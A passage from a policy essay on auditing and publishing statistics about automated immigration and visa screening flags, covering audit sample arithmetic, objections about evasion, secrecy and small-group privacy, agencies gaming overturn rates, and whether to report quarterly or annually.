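| Invented example | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Flags set aside | 1,000 | 1,000 |
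| Published overturn rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong flags upheld | 0 | 11,000 |
| Errors expected when others re-review 400 upheld flags | 0 | about 232 |

Agency A has accurate software and reviewers who catch every mistake. At Agency B, most flags are wrong, and reviewers catch only one wrong flag in 12. Both agencies could say in a press release that a person checks every flag and agrees with the software 95 percent of the time.

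An independent re-review would distinguish the agencies. Auditors would draw 400 flags at random from the 19,000 that each agency upheld. At Agency B, 11,000 of the 19,000 are wrong, so the auditors should find about 232 wrong flags in their sample (400 × 11,000 / 19,000). With a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, they could estimate that the agency had wrongly upheld between roughly 10,000 and 12,000 flags. Reviewing 400 files at 20 minutes each would take 133 hours, or about a month's work for one person.

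The auditors find no errors at Agency A, but this doesn't prove that there are none. If about 140 of the 19,000 upheld flags were wrong, a sample of 400 would miss all of them about one time in 20. This hardly matters, because the difference between the two agencies is so large. The difference would also remain large if the auditors made some mistakes. If they overlooked a fifth of the errors at Agency B, they would still find about 185.

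The result depends on the standard the auditors apply. Under the State Department's broad standard, they might have counted the revocation of Rümeysa Öztürk's visa as correct. They should instead check whether the evidence meets the legal criterion behind the flag, and publish that criterion with the result. Someone outside the program, such as the GAO or an inspector general, should draw the sample. The auditors should not know what the first reviewer decided, so the sample should also include some flags that reviewers set aside.

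### Objections to publication

An agency may fear that detailed figures would help people evade screening. If the published flag rate at one consulate fell from 8 to 1 percent, for example, a smuggler could start sending clients there. The usual totals reveal little, because a smuggler who learns that software flags 4 percent of applicants still doesn't know how to avoid being flagged. To reduce the risk, the agency could combine the figures for small consulates, delay the most detailed tables by a year and keep the screening rules secret. The public would get less detail but could still see whether most flags were wrong.

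A broader version of this objection concerns secrecy, since some screening uses classified records. But the DHS inspector general's 2022 audit gave totals for the Visa Security Program, and the government could probably release such figures every quarter. Officials also have to calculate refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality, because a country can join the visa waiver program only if its rate was below 3 percent in the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service. If even a total would reveal a secret source, the agency could send that total to Congress and tell the public that it had left a figure out. NAIAC thought that grouping uses by type of case reasonably balanced confidentiality and public scrutiny.

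Small groups need more protection. If three people from a small island country apply in one quarter and the software flags one of them, their neighbours may be able to guess who it was. Hiding any number below ten does not always prevent this, because a reader can sometimes recover the number by subtraction. If the table shows a total of 500 flags and the other countries add up to 499, the hidden number is one. A reader can also subtract across quarters when an agency hides one quarter's figure but publishes the other three and the yearly total. Grouping small countries into regions avoids this, but it also hides a possible problem with one of them.

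The cost of these reports depends mostly on what agencies already record. Software can count its own flags at almost no cost. Matching those flags to visa decisions is harder because DHS holds one set of records and the State Department holds the other. NAIAC's subcommittee expected this coordination problem. Some records don't exist. For example, the inspector general's auditors found that CBP had not kept detailed screening results. An agency would have to start saving such details before it could report on them, but it also needs them to check its own software.

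The hardest objection to answer is that agencies will try to make the figures look good. ICE did something similar even without a public report when it changed its detention score, partly to reduce how often supervisors had to override it. A published overturn rate would give managers another reason to want a particular number, which they could reach without helping anyone. Suppose reviewers set aside 50 of 1,000 flags. The agency then loosens its name matching, which adds 1,000 obviously wrong flags that reviewers clear in seconds. The overturn rate rises from 5 to 52.5 percent and the review looks much stricter, but the same 950 people still have a flag against them.

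Publishing several figures together makes this harder. In that example, the number of flags would double and the median review time would fall sharply, and both changes would make a reader suspicious. An audit of upheld flags would show no improvement, and managers can't easily influence the audit if outsiders choose the files. The law would also have to define a flag, or an agency could rename some of its flags "referrals" and stop counting them. Agencies would still have an incentive to look good, but an agency that publishes nothing can hide poor results without manipulating its figures.

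### Quarterly or annual publication

Quarterly reports show sudden changes sooner and more clearly than annual ones. ICE released about 10 percent of people before its June 2017 change and about 5 percent afterwards. If those rates and the number of cases stayed steady, an annual report for 2017 would have shown about 7 percent, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. A report on July to September would have shown about 5 percent and could have been published in October.

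Quarterly reports are better at exposing a bad practice that continues than at stopping a brief one, because they can come out too late. In spring 2025 ICE terminated thousands of foreign students' records, and DHS restored them on 25 April. Under the GRACE Act's 15-day deadline, a report covering April to June would have appeared in mid-July, long after the students had gone to court.

Annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones where the numbers are small. If a consulate handles 40 flags a quarter and reviewers overturn two, one more overturned flag raises the rate from 5 to 7.5 percent. Splitting a yearly audit sample of 400 upheld flags into four quarterly samples of 100 also doubles the margin of error for each quarter, to about 10 percentage points at Agency B. Keeping the margin at 5 points would require auditing 1,600 files a year, which would take about 533 hours.

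It would probably be best for the agency to publish simple counts and software changes every quarter, and audits, appeals and the figures for small countries once a year. ETIAS will have a similar combination of quarterly statistics and an annual report. This would also lighten the quarterly requirement, so Congress might be less tempted to weaken it the way it weakened the section 803 reports.

The GRACE Act also requires the president to explain to Congress any quarter in which the country admits less than 25% of the year's authorised refugees, and to send a plan to correct the shortfall. A law on automated screening could usefully copy this by requiring an agency to explain any quarter in which the number of flags doubled or the overturn rate halved. The cause might be harmless, such as a holiday rush or a better name-matching program, but the agency would have to report it while the people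 it had flagged could still use the explanation.
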